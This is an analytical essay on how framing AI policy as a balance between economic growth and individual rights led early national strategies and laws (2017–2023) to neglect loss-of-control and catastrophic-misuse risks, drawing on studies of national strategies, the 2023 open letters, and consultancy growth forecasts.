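# How the innovation-versus-rights framing shaped which AI risks early laws addressed

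## What the innovation-versus-rights framing is, and what could explain the missing risks

Between about 2017 and 2023, dozens of governments published national strategies, ethics guidelines or draft laws for artificial intelligence (AI), and a few passed binding rules. Most of these texts treat AI as a source of economic growth that also threatens individual rights. They discuss privacy, discrimination and national competitiveness far more than the danger that people might lose control of an AI system or that someone might use one to cause mass harm. Describing AI policy as a balance between growth and rights is one possible reason for that gap. Limited evidence at the time, the reach of existing law, lobbying, and copying between governments could each also explain it.

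### How a frame decides which harms count

In the study of politics and communication, to frame an issue is to select some of its features and make them salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. This definition comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which combined scattered uses of the word into one account. On that account, a complete frame consists of a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War. Reporters presented a civil war abroad as the problem and communist rebels as its cause, condemned it as atheistic aggression, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

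Suppose, to take an invented case, that a ministry has to explain in a few lines why it wants a policy on AI. One official drafts this:

> Artificial intelligence could raise national output by a tenth, and investment will go to the countries that adopt it first. People will use it only if they trust it. The ministry will fund research and training, and will require companies that use AI in hiring or lending to treat applicants fairly and protect their data.

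A colleague with the same briefing on the technology drafts this:

> Artificial intelligence systems are becoming more capable, and the companies that build them cannot fully predict what they will do. A system that finds software flaws so they can be fixed can also find them for someone attacking a power grid. The ministry will fund independent testing and require developers of the most capable systems to show, before release, that they can stop these systems.

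Both drafts could be accurate. The first describes the problem as lost growth and public distrust, with a careless employer or bank as the likely culprit, and proposes investment and rules on fair treatment. It covers harm to a rejected job applicant but not a blackout, because nothing in the paragraph leads there. The second draft covers the blackout and leaves out the job applicant. A civil servant turning one of these drafts into a programme would list different harms depending on which draft they used, without ever having dismissed any.

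Entman held that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. 72 percent chose the safe option when it was worded as "200 people will be saved", and 22 percent chose it when it was worded as "400 people will die". Entman borrowed a survey example that is closer to AI policy. Most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question mentioned civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it mentioned public health.

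However, survey respondents answer on the spot, while legislators have months to decide and hear from staff and lobbyists, so effects of this size may not carry over to them. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced readers.

### Growth against rights, and two other ways to describe the subject

The innovation-versus-rights framing describes AI policy as a trade-off between economic gain from AI and protection of individuals from particular uses of it. People who share this framing can still disagree bitterly. An industry association may want lighter rules and a civil-liberties group stricter ones, but both assume the question is how much of one good to give up for the other. Their disagreement can make the debate seem complete even when it leaves out other questions. Entman described a similar pattern in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War,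 in which elites argued over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone argued for negotiation.

In a safety framing, the problem is the worst an AI system could do and whether its operators could stop it, and the remedies are testing, containment and sometimes delay. In a national-security framing, the problem is that an adversary may get ahead or attack, and the usual remedy is to build faster while denying the adversary the means to do either. The two framings overlap on weapons but differ on how fast AI should be developed.

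*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) coded 63 US federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020, some 2,300 pages, for three frames: innovation, ethics and geopolitics. Innovation appeared in 59 documents and ethics in 57, but measured by how often each frame came up, innovation was dominant in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4.

The word "versus" also overstates the opposition. Schiff found that officials often wrote about ethics as a means to growth. The Department of Commerce, for example, noted that suspicions of bias may slow the adoption of AI, which makes fair treatment a way to keep customers' trust and sell more. The study's coding scheme had no separate frame for safety, and listed safety, hostile use and the alignment of AI with human values among the policy problems. That was reasonable for the period, but it limits what the study can show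 about the missing risks.

### Four kinds of risk

Two relevant risks, discrimination and privacy loss, are familiar from other fields of law. Discrimination occurs when an AI system treats individuals or groups unequally, often based on race or gender. Privacy loss occurs when a system leaks sensitive personal data or infers private facts about people without their consent. Both definitions follow *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published lists into 24 categories.

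Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. The nearest category in the repository, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", is wider because it includes misbehaviour that an engineer could quickly fix. Despite its similar name, the category "loss of human agency" mostly concerns people who hand their decisions over to machines.

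Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Slattery and colleagues also list "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception, hacking or acquiring weapons. These could lead to mass harm if a malicious user exploits them, if the system has the wrong goals, or if it malfunctions, so a rule about dangerous capabilities may apply to both loss of control and misuse.

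### Why the framing might filter out loss of control and catastrophic misuse

Someone has to claim a right. A woman whose job application was rejected by an algorithm can complain to a regulator, find a lawyer and appear in a newspaper. The people who would die in an engineered epidemic cannot be identified in advance, and no one can show an injury before it happens. An official weighing growth against the claims of individuals therefore has no claims from them to consider.

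The framing also directs attention to how AI is used. Legislators can list settings such as hiring, lending and policing, where AI affects decisions about people. But a model that can help design a pathogen has that ability whatever its buyer bought it for. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, made this objection to the draft European AI Act, which presumed that how serious a risk is depends on the area of deployment. They considered the presumption useful for AI in critical infrastructure but insufficient as a guide to AI risk in general.

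Existing laws could also explain why early AI laws left out some risks. Many countries already had discrimination and data protection laws that officials could extend to algorithms, but none had a law on machines that escape human correction. Existing law partly covers catastrophic misuse, because criminal law and weapons treaties bind the attacker, but not the company whose model the attacker used.

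This explanation is a hypothesis, and the available counts only partly support it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents, both enacted and proposed, from January 2020 to January 2026. Privacy came up in 184 of them and AI pursuing its own goals in 38, which fits the hypothesis. But cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 112, more than the 87 that covered unfair discrimination, which doesn't fit. One plausible reason is that 415 of the documents mention national security, a field that routinely deals with other people's weapons. If so, the security framing drew attention to the misuse of AI but not to the loss of control over it.

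Environmental harm also appeared in just 38 documents and the concentration of power in 21, though neither is a distant prospect. Hung and colleagues observe that the documents cover a harm least when it is complicated, builds up gradually or affects people indirectly, and when nobody is clearly responsible for it. This pattern fits the part of the hypothesis about missing claimants better than it fits a general reluctance to think about the future.

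Counts like these measure attention, and the results depend on how attention is measured. If only detailed provisions count, privacy ties with cyberattacks and weapons at 48 documents each. The study also pools six years of documents, so it cannot show when any change occurred. A language model coded the documents, and the MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the underlying map of about 1,000 mostly American documents, warns that the model tends to mark a risk as covered when a text merely uses governance language.

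Motives are harder to establish. People bargain over a strategy paper, and they may accept the same sentence for quite different reasons. Schiff worked from published executive-branch texts and did not study the private meetings and lobbying behind them. Finding out why a passage was removed requires drafts, lobbying records or the recollections of people who were in the room. Policy documents also don't show effects. A risk with little AI-specific text may fall under a strict general law, as is often true in finance and medicine. There may also be no one to enforce the rules on a risk that gets many pages.

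### Five explanations that the cases can test

If the framing caused the omission, officials didn't consider these risks because describing AI policy as innovation versus rights gave them no reason to. The same risks should then be missing from texts of every kind, including those with no legal force.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the evidence for the missing risks was weak. Häggström (2024) recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that, as late as 2020 and 2021, forecasts of AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future tended to put it decades away. The most ambitious forecast, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gave a median date thirty years off. A minister with a four-year term could reasonably have left the matter to a successor. But the idea had reached at least one government by 2021, when the US National Intelligence Council listed "runaway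 AI" as an existential risk alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

A shortage of incidents cannot be the whole reason some risks stayed off the agenda, because fairness and bias got onto it without much citation of incidents. Evidence of biased algorithms was plentiful by 2020, including wrongful arrests and sexist hiring software, but American officials made little use of that either. Schiff found that only 10 of the 63 documents cited any scandal, disaster or protest, while 40 cited events such as technical advances, military developments or adoption by industry. Fairness and bias still came up as a problem in 41 documents.

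A third possible explanation is that existing laws and agency mandates limited which risks were addressed. Legislators extend the laws they have, and agencies keep to what their mandates allow. Schiff gives the example of the American road-safety agency, which is comfortable dealing with the safety of self-driving cars but has no instrument for addressing social inequality. This explanation is very similar to the filter hypothesis, since both depend partly on the absence of a statute. Researchers can use strategies and ethics guidelines to tell the two apart, because a government needs no legal basis to mention a danger in a strategy.

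Another possible explanation is public affairs, the organised work by firms, associations or campaign groups to influence policy, including lobbying. Companies with products to sell have an interest in narrow duties, and rights organisations have members, lawyers and decades of practice. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) argue in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* that the rapid spread of generative AI further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. The effect of that power is hard to predict, since some critics accuse the same companies of promoting talk of extinction to head off regulation. Lobbying may also work by influencing the framing. Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", meaning that it shows who competed successfully to shape the text.

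Finally, governments copy one another in several ways, which can explain why a gap spread from one country to the next but not why the first country had it.

| Explanation | What the cases should show if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The framing | Officials omit both risks even from non-binding texts, or recast them as questions of growth and trust; the risks enter when the description changes | Authors who balance growth against rights and still treat both risks at length |
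| Weak evidence | Attention rises after demonstrations of dangerous capability, at about the same time in most countries | Early attention without demonstrations, or long silence after them |
| Legal templates and competences | Statutes omit risks that no existing law or agency covers, while strategies by the same government include them | The same gap in both kinds of text |
| Organised interests | Passages on these risks change between drafts in the direction that lobbyists requested | A gap that predates any recorded lobbying |
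| Copying | Later laws repeat the categories, wording and gaps of a foreign model, even where local conditions differ | The same gap in countries that drew on no common model |

Several of these explanations can apply to one law. A European drafter might leave out loss of control for lack of a legal basis, and a drafter elsewhere might then leave it out because the European text did.

### The policy window of 2023

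The political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that three streams of activity run through government more or less independently. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise them in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention, the policy stream holds ideas and ready solutions, and the political stream holds the conditions that make leaders receptive, such as the public mood. The agenda can change during a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who spend their time and money on bringing the streams together. Their proposals survive in the policy stream if they seem feasible and officials can reconcile them with prevailing values.

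The theory is popular and easy to misuse. DeLeo and colleagues quote a review which found that its users share terms but define them differently, and almost any reform can be attributed to a window after the fact. It is safer to date a window's opening by events that anyone can check.

For AI there are three such events. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people, including politicians, tried a capable language model for themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a temporary halt to the most powerful AI experiments and warning of AI systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction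 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Prominent researchers and executives signed it.

In Kingdon's terms, the chatbot and the two letters mainly affected the problem and political streams. The March letter proposed a moratorium, which few governments were likely to find feasible, and the May statement made no proposal. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) writes that groups concerned with the most capable models nevertheless saw their chance and worked hard to use it. Looking back, Leicht judged that the policy window had been too small for their ambitions.

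The opening helps to date changes in the laws but is less useful for deciding what caused them. Within a few months, public attention rose, forecast timelines shortened and the large AI companies gained influence, so a law that changed in 2023 could have changed for any of these reasons. The order of drafts within a single case is more informative, as is whether a new provision survived after the excitement faded.

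### Researchers on present harms and researchers on long-term risk

Governments that looked for expert advice in 2023 found two communities. AI ethics researchers focus on harms from systems already in use, such as bias, loss of privacy, disinformation and energy consumption, while AI safety researchers focus on what happens if AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control. Outsiders can easily miss this division. Häggström describes how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety and admitted that only months earlier he had thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing.

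The open letters made the dispute public. Sætra and Danaher sort the critics' objections into five: the risks are speculative, and the warnings divert attention from present harm, serve as a tactic against regulation, stand in the way of AI's benefits, and feed hype. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called existential risk a fantasy and said the extinction statement interfered with regulation. The law professor Ryan Calo accepted a large danger but disputed its mechanism, replying that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating inequality, corrupting information and exploiting natural resources.

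On the other side, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton held that replacement by a more intelligent species of machine is the more serious threat, though he agreed that discrimination is happening now and needs urgent attention. Häggström, who discloses that he works mainly on safety, finds the hostility lopsided because calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology unleashed; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which speaks for communities that AI already harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each story narrows the range of policies its believers can take seriously. They also claim that the critical view, represented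 by the Distributed AI Research Institute, informed the European AI Act's focus on present harms, but three manifestos cannot establish that, and they did not trace the Act's drafting. Their comparison does show that Andreessen and the critics of present harms can oppose each other within the innovation-versus-rights framing, while the concern about superintelligence falls outside it.

Attempts to bring the ethics and safety communities together began before the letters. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argued for an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties settle on a policy while still disagreeing about the reasons for it. Algorithm audits and bans on certain military uses are candidates, since each community could support them for its own reasons. The approach suits legislatures, which routinely reach such agreements. But the two communities may agree on few policies,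 and a moratorium on training powerful models is probably not among them.

Sætra and Danaher applied the methods of corporate risk management. They placed each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, tentatively rating human extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination as extremely likely but smaller in scale. They think governments could plan for immediate and existential risks together, as a chemical company plans for both tomorrow's spill and the end of its business model. For each risk, the options are to tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity. But the grid requires probabilities, and they concede that existential threats are extremely hard to evaluate. They also expect that critics who see talk of such threats as a cover for powerful interests would refuse to use the grid.

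Häggström would drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term" risk. By 2024, estimates often put the decisive advances less than ten years away, and calling something that close "long-term" can cause confusion.

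## What national AI strategies said about risk, 2017–2021

Canada adopted the first national AI strategy in 2017, and by early 2021 more than 40 states and regional organisations had published one. A national AI strategy is a government's general plan for the technology, usually covering research, training and the use of AI in companies and public services, with some discussion of ethics or regulation. Since a strategy needs no legal basis, it should show which dangers officials had in mind.

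In *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (2021), Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, of the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital and Stanford University, reviewed strategies from over 30 states, plus one from the European Union and one from the Nordic and Baltic countries. They counted a document as a strategy only if its policies aimed to maximise the benefits of AI and minimise its costs. A government paper solely about preventing AI disasters might not have qualified, so some of the balance between benefits and harms in these texts reflects this selection rule.

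### Forty strategies, but far fewer independent decisions

Twenty-four of the countries with strategies were European. In December 2018 the European Commission asked member states to produce strategies by mid-2019. According to Bradley and colleagues, European governments generally followed the Commission's guidance, and even countries outside the Union looked to it. Consistent with this account, 17 of 31 stand-alone strategies available in English by late 2021 appeared in 2019.

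Governments elsewhere also borrowed ideas from other countries. The strategies of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar shared goals, chiefly business-friendly data rules. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues) analysed 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and found that some drafters openly acknowledged reviewing other countries' policies. Officials also discussed their plans at the World Economic Forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

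When two dozen European strategies leave out the same risk, that is weak evidence of what each government thought, because they may have copied from the Commission's guidance. Copying cannot explain the earliest strategies, though, since Canada and China published theirs before the Commission had issued any guidance.

### The danger of falling behind

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, read 14 official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, focusing more on the structure of the argument than on the policies. They found nearly the same argument in all four countries. According to the documents, AI is a revolution that will arrive whatever anyone does, each country must adopt it because others are racing to exploit it, and each needs leadership because nobody can foresee all the consequences. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the call for leadership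 fits poorly with the first claim, because leaders can decide little about a force that nobody can stop.

The countries differed in what they wanted AI for. German officials wrote about manufacturing and self-determination, French ones about a humanist project, American ones about free markets and workers, and Chinese ones about social order as well as growth. Officials in all four countries wrote about growth and competition, the innovation side of the innovation-versus-rights framing, but their concern for the individual varied.

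The strategies' most dramatic warnings were also about the AI race. The US Department of Defense wrote that failure to adopt AI would make its systems irrelevant to the country's defence, weaken alliances, lower living standards and strain societies built on individual freedom. The German government wrote in its technology strategy that "the fast beat the slow". No one in 2018 could show that adopting AI slowly would have such effects on a society, although consultancies' growth forecasts gave the economic claims some support. Weak evidence therefore does not fully explain why the strategies left out other large-scale dangers, since governments were willing to speculate about disasters caused by too little AI.

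The drafters were interested in the future. Several of the seven experts and human-rights advocates whom Bradley and colleagues interviewed complained that strategies dealt only with future AI and failed to assess what existing systems were doing.

The story of an unstoppable revolution also limits the available remedies. If AI will arrive regardless, a government can prepare for it, steer it or soften its effects, but has no reason to consider delaying a system until someone has shown it is safe. Bareis and Katzenbach make the related point that such language reduces human choice to adapting, reacting and mitigating. They chose passages to illustrate an interpretation and did not count how much of each document the story occupied, so their method suits arguments of this kind better than claims about frequency.

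### What governments planned to do

Counts of policy measures are a useful check on the rhetoric of national AI strategies. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, examined the strategies of 22 countries and the European Union, all published by the end of 2020, and listed every measure each government proposed to reach its goals. They found 1,829, from 10 in Austria's strategy to 219 in China's.

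The researchers recorded 816 direct public investments, in areas such as research programmes and computing infrastructure, but only 158 laws and other binding rules. Not all of the binding rules restricted AI. Some would change immigration law to attract skilled workers, and others would create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision while officials assess whether the rules need to change.

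Four hundred of the measures (22 percent) had some link to the responsible development of AI. That figure overstates the attention to harm, because Djeffal and colleagues also counted plans to use AI for good purposes, such as a Chinese scheme to give early warning of pollution. Measures to safeguard rights, freedoms and other interests made up 12.7 percent.

Many governments that planned to promote AI also planned to regulate it, contrary to what a simple trade-off would predict. Djeffal and colleagues compared each strategy with four ideal types, including an "entrepreneurial" state that invests in and directs the technology and a "regulatory" state that sets binding rules and creates oversight bodies. Thirteen strategies resembled the entrepreneurial type, thirteen resembled the regulatory type, and ten of these resembled both. The main division was between governments that planned to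 do a lot and those that planned to leave matters to companies. The share of measures concerned with responsibility had little to do with either approach.

These counts give a small advisory council the same weight as a billion-euro research programme, and they cover plans rather than results. Still, a government that proposes five investments for every binding rule has probably not organised its strategy around preventing harm.

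All 31 English-language strategies include plans to train or attract skilled people, and about two dozen discuss research, ethics and regulation. Only eight cover national security as a separate subject, and they mostly discuss how AI could be used for it, in military systems, policing, border checks and cyber defence.

### How thinly the strategies treated rights

The strategies contain little detail about rights, which suggests that they did not balance growth against rights. Bradley and colleagues found that a majority mention human rights, but usually in passing or in a general statement of commitment. Privacy, the right mentioned most often, appears in 15 strategies, at most half of those they reviewed, and equality or non-discrimination appears in 14. Four strategies discuss the right to a remedy when something goes wrong, three discuss freedom of thought, expression or information,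 and two discuss the right to work.

The reviewers were more troubled by the lack of detail. Governments that had specific plans for research grants and university posts wrote only that they would mitigate harms, without explaining how. Finland's first strategy acknowledged predictions that AI would leave people with less work and less secure incomes, then dismissed them in the next sentence without evidence. Denmark was an exception. It set out six principles, including human dignity and the ability to explain a decision, and attached actions to them, including a data ethics council and clearer legal responsibility for AI.

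*Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, found a similar order of priorities. Its analysts looked for five goals: research, access to data, ethical algorithms, governance of AI and better public services. Research and data were the most widely shared. Democracies paid more attention to ethics and governance than authoritarian states did. Some governments promised better public services without the conditions to deliver them, which led the analysts to suspect other motives.

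Most national AI strategies were written to promote growth. They treated rights as a limit on how a country should pursue it, and officials often stated that limit and did nothing more with it. The premise that early AI policy balanced innovation against rights therefore needs correcting, at least for these strategies. Bradley and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the focus on innovation and economic benefit as consistent across most strategies and the treatment of rights as inconsistent.

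The national strategies were about other subjects and gave little space to harms of any kind. Privacy and discrimination took up little of the text, so they cannot have crowded out loss of control by filling the documents. The innovation-versus-rights framing may still have influenced which harms were included. Bradley and colleagues note that existing statements of AI principles often include human control of technology, but that its link to human rights is less clear than that of privacy or non-discrimination. An official who used rights as a checklist would have found privacy on it but might not have thought of human control.

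It is hard to tell why a strategy left a subject out, however. Some of Bradley and colleagues' interviewees suggested that certain European governments left out human rights because they took them for granted. Lithuania, for example, relied on the European Union's ethics guidelines. A government could reasonably take privacy protection for granted, because courts and regulators already provided it, but not protection against loss of control over AI, which no existing law covered.

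Organizations outside national governments often raised more concerns. Ulnicane and colleagues studied 49 documents from think tanks, consultancies, civil society groups and international bodies, as well as governments in the European Union and the United States. Besides unemployment and bias, a major concern was that a few large technology companies held too much power over AI. The proposed remedies were wider public participation and a more active state that would both promote AI and guarantee protection against its risks. This again combines two roles that a strict trade-off would separate. But the most forceful passages on corporate power come from the British think tank IPPR, the research institute AI Now and an advisory committee of the European Union, so they are poor evidence that ministers shared the concern.

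By then, warnings about AI from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had received wide coverage, as Ulnicane and colleagues mention in their account of the public controversy. The strategies' drafters almost certainly knew that some prominent people feared harms worse than bias.

### France's Villani report

France's strategy drew on a March 2018 report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Villani wanted the state to be a main driver of AI and to set an example by using it in public services. He also recommended building on the French economy's existing strengths. Bareis and Katzenbach cite passages making this recommendation as evidence of the race story.

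The French strategy focuses mostly on social risks. Bradley and colleagues describe its main concerns as opaque decisions, lack of accountability and discrimination, and list it among the few strategies that discuss work and freedom of expression. The strategy proposed to address discrimination and opacity partly by considering ethics while designing an algorithm, instead of relying only on the training of engineers. For inequality, Villani proposed an inclusion policy to keep AI from widening social and economic gaps and to have the government use it to reduce exclusion and the concentration of wealth. Ulnicane and colleagues highlight this as going further than the British House of Lords, which hoped only to avoid an increase in inequality. Villani also called for public debate on ethics and the future of work.

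In a speech that month, President Emmanuel Macron warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology stops being an instrument of freedom and becomes a means of control by authority. Protecting civil liberties would address that serious risk, but not the separate risk that no one could control the machines.

### India's discussion paper

Three months later NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a discussion paper under the slogan "AI for All". According to Bradley and colleagues, its main ethical concern was inclusion, meaning that AI should benefit the whole of society. On this view, much of the risk is that some people will get too little of the technology. Wider adoption is then part of the remedy, so concerns about fairness and growth lead to much the same programme.

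The paper makes specific commitments on privacy. One passage, quoted by Brookings, would allow anonymised data to be shared for AI if citizens had given informed consent, which would protect people while supplying developers with data. The paper acknowledges the problem of biased algorithms but makes no comparable commitments on it. It engages with ethical and regulatory questions more deeply than most governments in the region did, but leaves the drafting of ethical principles as a separate task.

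The French and Indian strategies are a small test of the idea that governments write about the risks their laws already cover. India had no general data protection statute until 2023, and its officials made detailed promises about privacy. France was about to come under the EU's strict new data protection law, and Bradley and colleagues do not list its strategy among those that discuss privacy as a right. In this pair, officials seem to have used a strategy to fill a legal gap. But German and Dutch officials, who were subject to the same EU law, did discuss privacy, so the pattern may be accidental.

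The secondary accounts of both documents are little help on general AI and loss of control. They describe no passage on an AI system that escapes correction or on an attacker who uses AI to cause mass harm, but their writers were studying human rights, national visions and the role of the state, and would have had little reason to mention one.

### Weapons, misuse and long-term risk

Brookings found that some early national strategies mention using AI for weapons, while others condemn wars fought with it. Tim Dutton, a policy analyst who compared early strategies, wrote in 2018 that governments were concentrating their regulatory efforts on autonomous cars and autonomous weapons. But the debate about autonomous weapons concerns how much an army should let a machine decide. A treaty on armies' use of these weapons would not cover the catastrophic misuse that could come from a terrorist group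 or a criminal with access to a capable model.

South Korea's strategy addresses misuse more generally. It proposes a charter of ethics, with guidance for developers and users, to minimise "any potential abuse or misuse" of the technology. A charter can help a careless developer but would do little to stop someone who intended harm, which suggests that the drafters had ordinary misconduct in mind.

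Of the passages that Bradley and colleagues reproduce, one from Singapore comes closest to addressing long-term risk. Although its strategy was growth-minded, the government promised to study the "systemic risks and long-term impact of AI" and to involve sociologists, ethicists, economists and lawyers as well as engineers. The passage does not specify which systemic risks, but the mix of disciplines suggests a focus on effects on society more than on the behaviour of very capable systems.

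It is unclear how many strategies mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could perform all human cognitive tasks, or loss of control, because none of these three reviews set out to count such references. Djeffal and colleagues coded types of policy measure, the Brookings analysts coded goals, and Bradley and colleagues looked for references to rights. Bradley and colleagues describe AGI as speculative. Britain's strategy was published in September 2021, too late for their review or the one by Djeffal and colleagues.

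### Whether later texts changed

Finland's AI strategy had dismissed predictions about jobs, but in follow-up reports Finnish officials discussed the difficulties much more openly, especially those concerning trust, security and the nature of work. Bradley and colleagues recorded this change by early 2021, well before ChatGPT. A government could therefore widen its list of risks without a policy window, though the risks Finland added were still social and economic.

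*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) reports how often ten terms occur in official texts from ten countries, the European Union and several international organisations. Most of the texts date from 2022 to 2025, but Norway's is its 2020 strategy. The table converts some of the paper's percentages into occurrences per 10,000 words.

| Official text | "risk" | "safe" | "privacy" | "ethic" |
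|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, national strategy, 2020 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| South Africa, policy framework, 2024 | 17 | 20 | 11 | 53 |
| European Union, AI Act, 2024 | 89 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| United States, memoranda to federal agencies, 2025 | 52 | 30 | 19 | 2 |
| Japan, interim report and AI bill, 2025 | 23 | 4 | 4 | 21 |

The Norwegian strategy uses words about ethics more than three times as often as words about risk. All four later texts use "risk" more often than Norway's did, and the European and American ones use it far more than "ethic". However, a single document cannot represent the first wave, and a law naturally differs in vocabulary from a strategy. Counting the word "risk" also doesn't show which risks a text addresses. In the EU AI Act, "high-risk" is the legal label for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and the American memoranda require "risk management" when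 federal agencies use AI for important purposes. Much of the increase could reflect the same concerns about individuals, expressed in the language of regulators instead of ethicists.

Koundouri and colleagues also report that none of the official texts addresses AGI. If that is right, governments were still avoiding the subject two years after the open letters of 2023. But AGI is not among the ten terms in their published counts, and they do not explain how they searched for it. A search for the abbreviation would miss a passage on "general AI" or "strong AI", or a description of a system that its operators could not shut down. The result is also of limited use for the first wave, since only a few of the texts are that old. One is India's 2018 paper, but the study combines its word counts with those of other Indian texts, including an information technology law from 2000.

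Hung and colleagues used a better method for this purpose in their study of American federal documents, because they looked for the danger itself rather than a single name for it. Their low count for AI pursuing its own goals suggests that the subject was rare but not absent in American official texts.

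## Growth forecasts and cost estimates from consultancies and think tanks

Officials who promised growth from AI could cite outside figures. The best known comes from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which forecast in June 2017 that AI would add 15.7 trillion dollars to world output in 2030. Four years later, opponents of the EU's draft AI Act could cite a think tank's estimate that the law would cost 31 billion euros. Both estimates depend on assumptions that people often left out when they repeated the totals.

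### How PwC and Accenture modelled growth

PwC launched its forecast at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China. *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030* (Chainey, 2017), an article for the Forum's website, reported that world output "will be 14% higher" because of AI, whereas PwC had written "up to 14%".

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains the method. Economists estimated how much AI raises firms' productivity, using historical data and earlier PwC work on which jobs machines could take over. PwC's specialists and the German research organisation Fraunhofer scored types of product on how far AI could improve their quality, tailor them to buyers or save buyers time. The economists then fed both sets of results, along with assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI, into a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates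 how households, firms and governments across the whole economy respond to one another's spending and prices.

The 15.7 trillion dollars is the extra output PwC projects for 2030 alone, on top of a baseline of 114 trillion. On PwC's figures, the world economy would grow about 3 percent a year from 2016 to 2030 without the new AI and about 4 percent with it.

More than half of the gain in 2030, some 9.1 trillion dollars, comes from consumers buying better and more personalised products. The evidence was thinnest here, because PwC found little quantitative research on how AI affects product quality. Its economists relied on theory and expert judgement to turn the scores into inputs. When they tested the effect of cutting the assumed benefit to consumers by 35 percent, the total fell only to 15.2 trillion. It fell to 11.2 trillion if adoption took ten years longer. PwC also tested a late surge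 in adoption. It did not subtract anything for harm that AI might do in any of the three tests.

Accenture, another consultancy, had published a bolder forecast in 2016 that AI could double annual growth rates in twelve developed economies by 2035. Its modellers treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital, rather than as a technology that makes those inputs more productive. Much of the result follows from that choice, because an input that can do the work of employees and that firms can accumulate like machinery will raise growth in almost any model.

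### Citing, drafting and resemblance

Two early government documents repeat Accenture's figures. In their October 2017 review of the British AI industry for the government, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti cited an estimate that AI could add 814 billion dollars to the economy by 2035 and raise annual growth from 2.5 to 3.9 percent. NITI Aayog's 2018 discussion paper for India cited an estimate of 1.3 extra percentage points of annual growth by 2035. These citations do not show that Accenture influenced the recommendations in either document.

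Consultancies were sometimes more directly involved. The British embassy commissioned a 2018 report from Oxford Insights, a British firm, and C Minds, a Mexican one, on what an AI strategy for Mexico should contain. Oxford Insights also ranks governments by their readiness for AI, and later editions give credit for having a national strategy. A firm that both ranks and advises governments has an obvious interest in more of them wanting strategies.

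The World Economic Forum published a template for national AI strategies in 2019. George James Consulting's *Developing a national AI strategy* (2023) summarizes it as a "minimum viable" strategy with five parts: data-protection laws and ethics, research, workforce preparation, investment in strategic sectors, and international collaboration. Officials were to begin by listing their country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. A government that covered all five parts would have dealt with privacy but could have left out loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Officials could have listed those risks as threats, but nothing in the five parts would have prompted them to do so.

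Most national strategies cover skills, research and ethics, as the template does. But Canada, China, France and India had published theirs before 2019, and the Forum advised governments to follow best practice, so the template may describe what the first governments had already done. Without drafts or correspondence, the resemblance is weak evidence of influence in either direction.

### Why the gains had figures and the harms did not

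An official can put a growth forecast into a funding request, but someone who wants to restrict AI because it might treat job applicants unfairly has nothing comparable to cite. This gives the innovation side an advantage even when everyone involved takes rights seriously.

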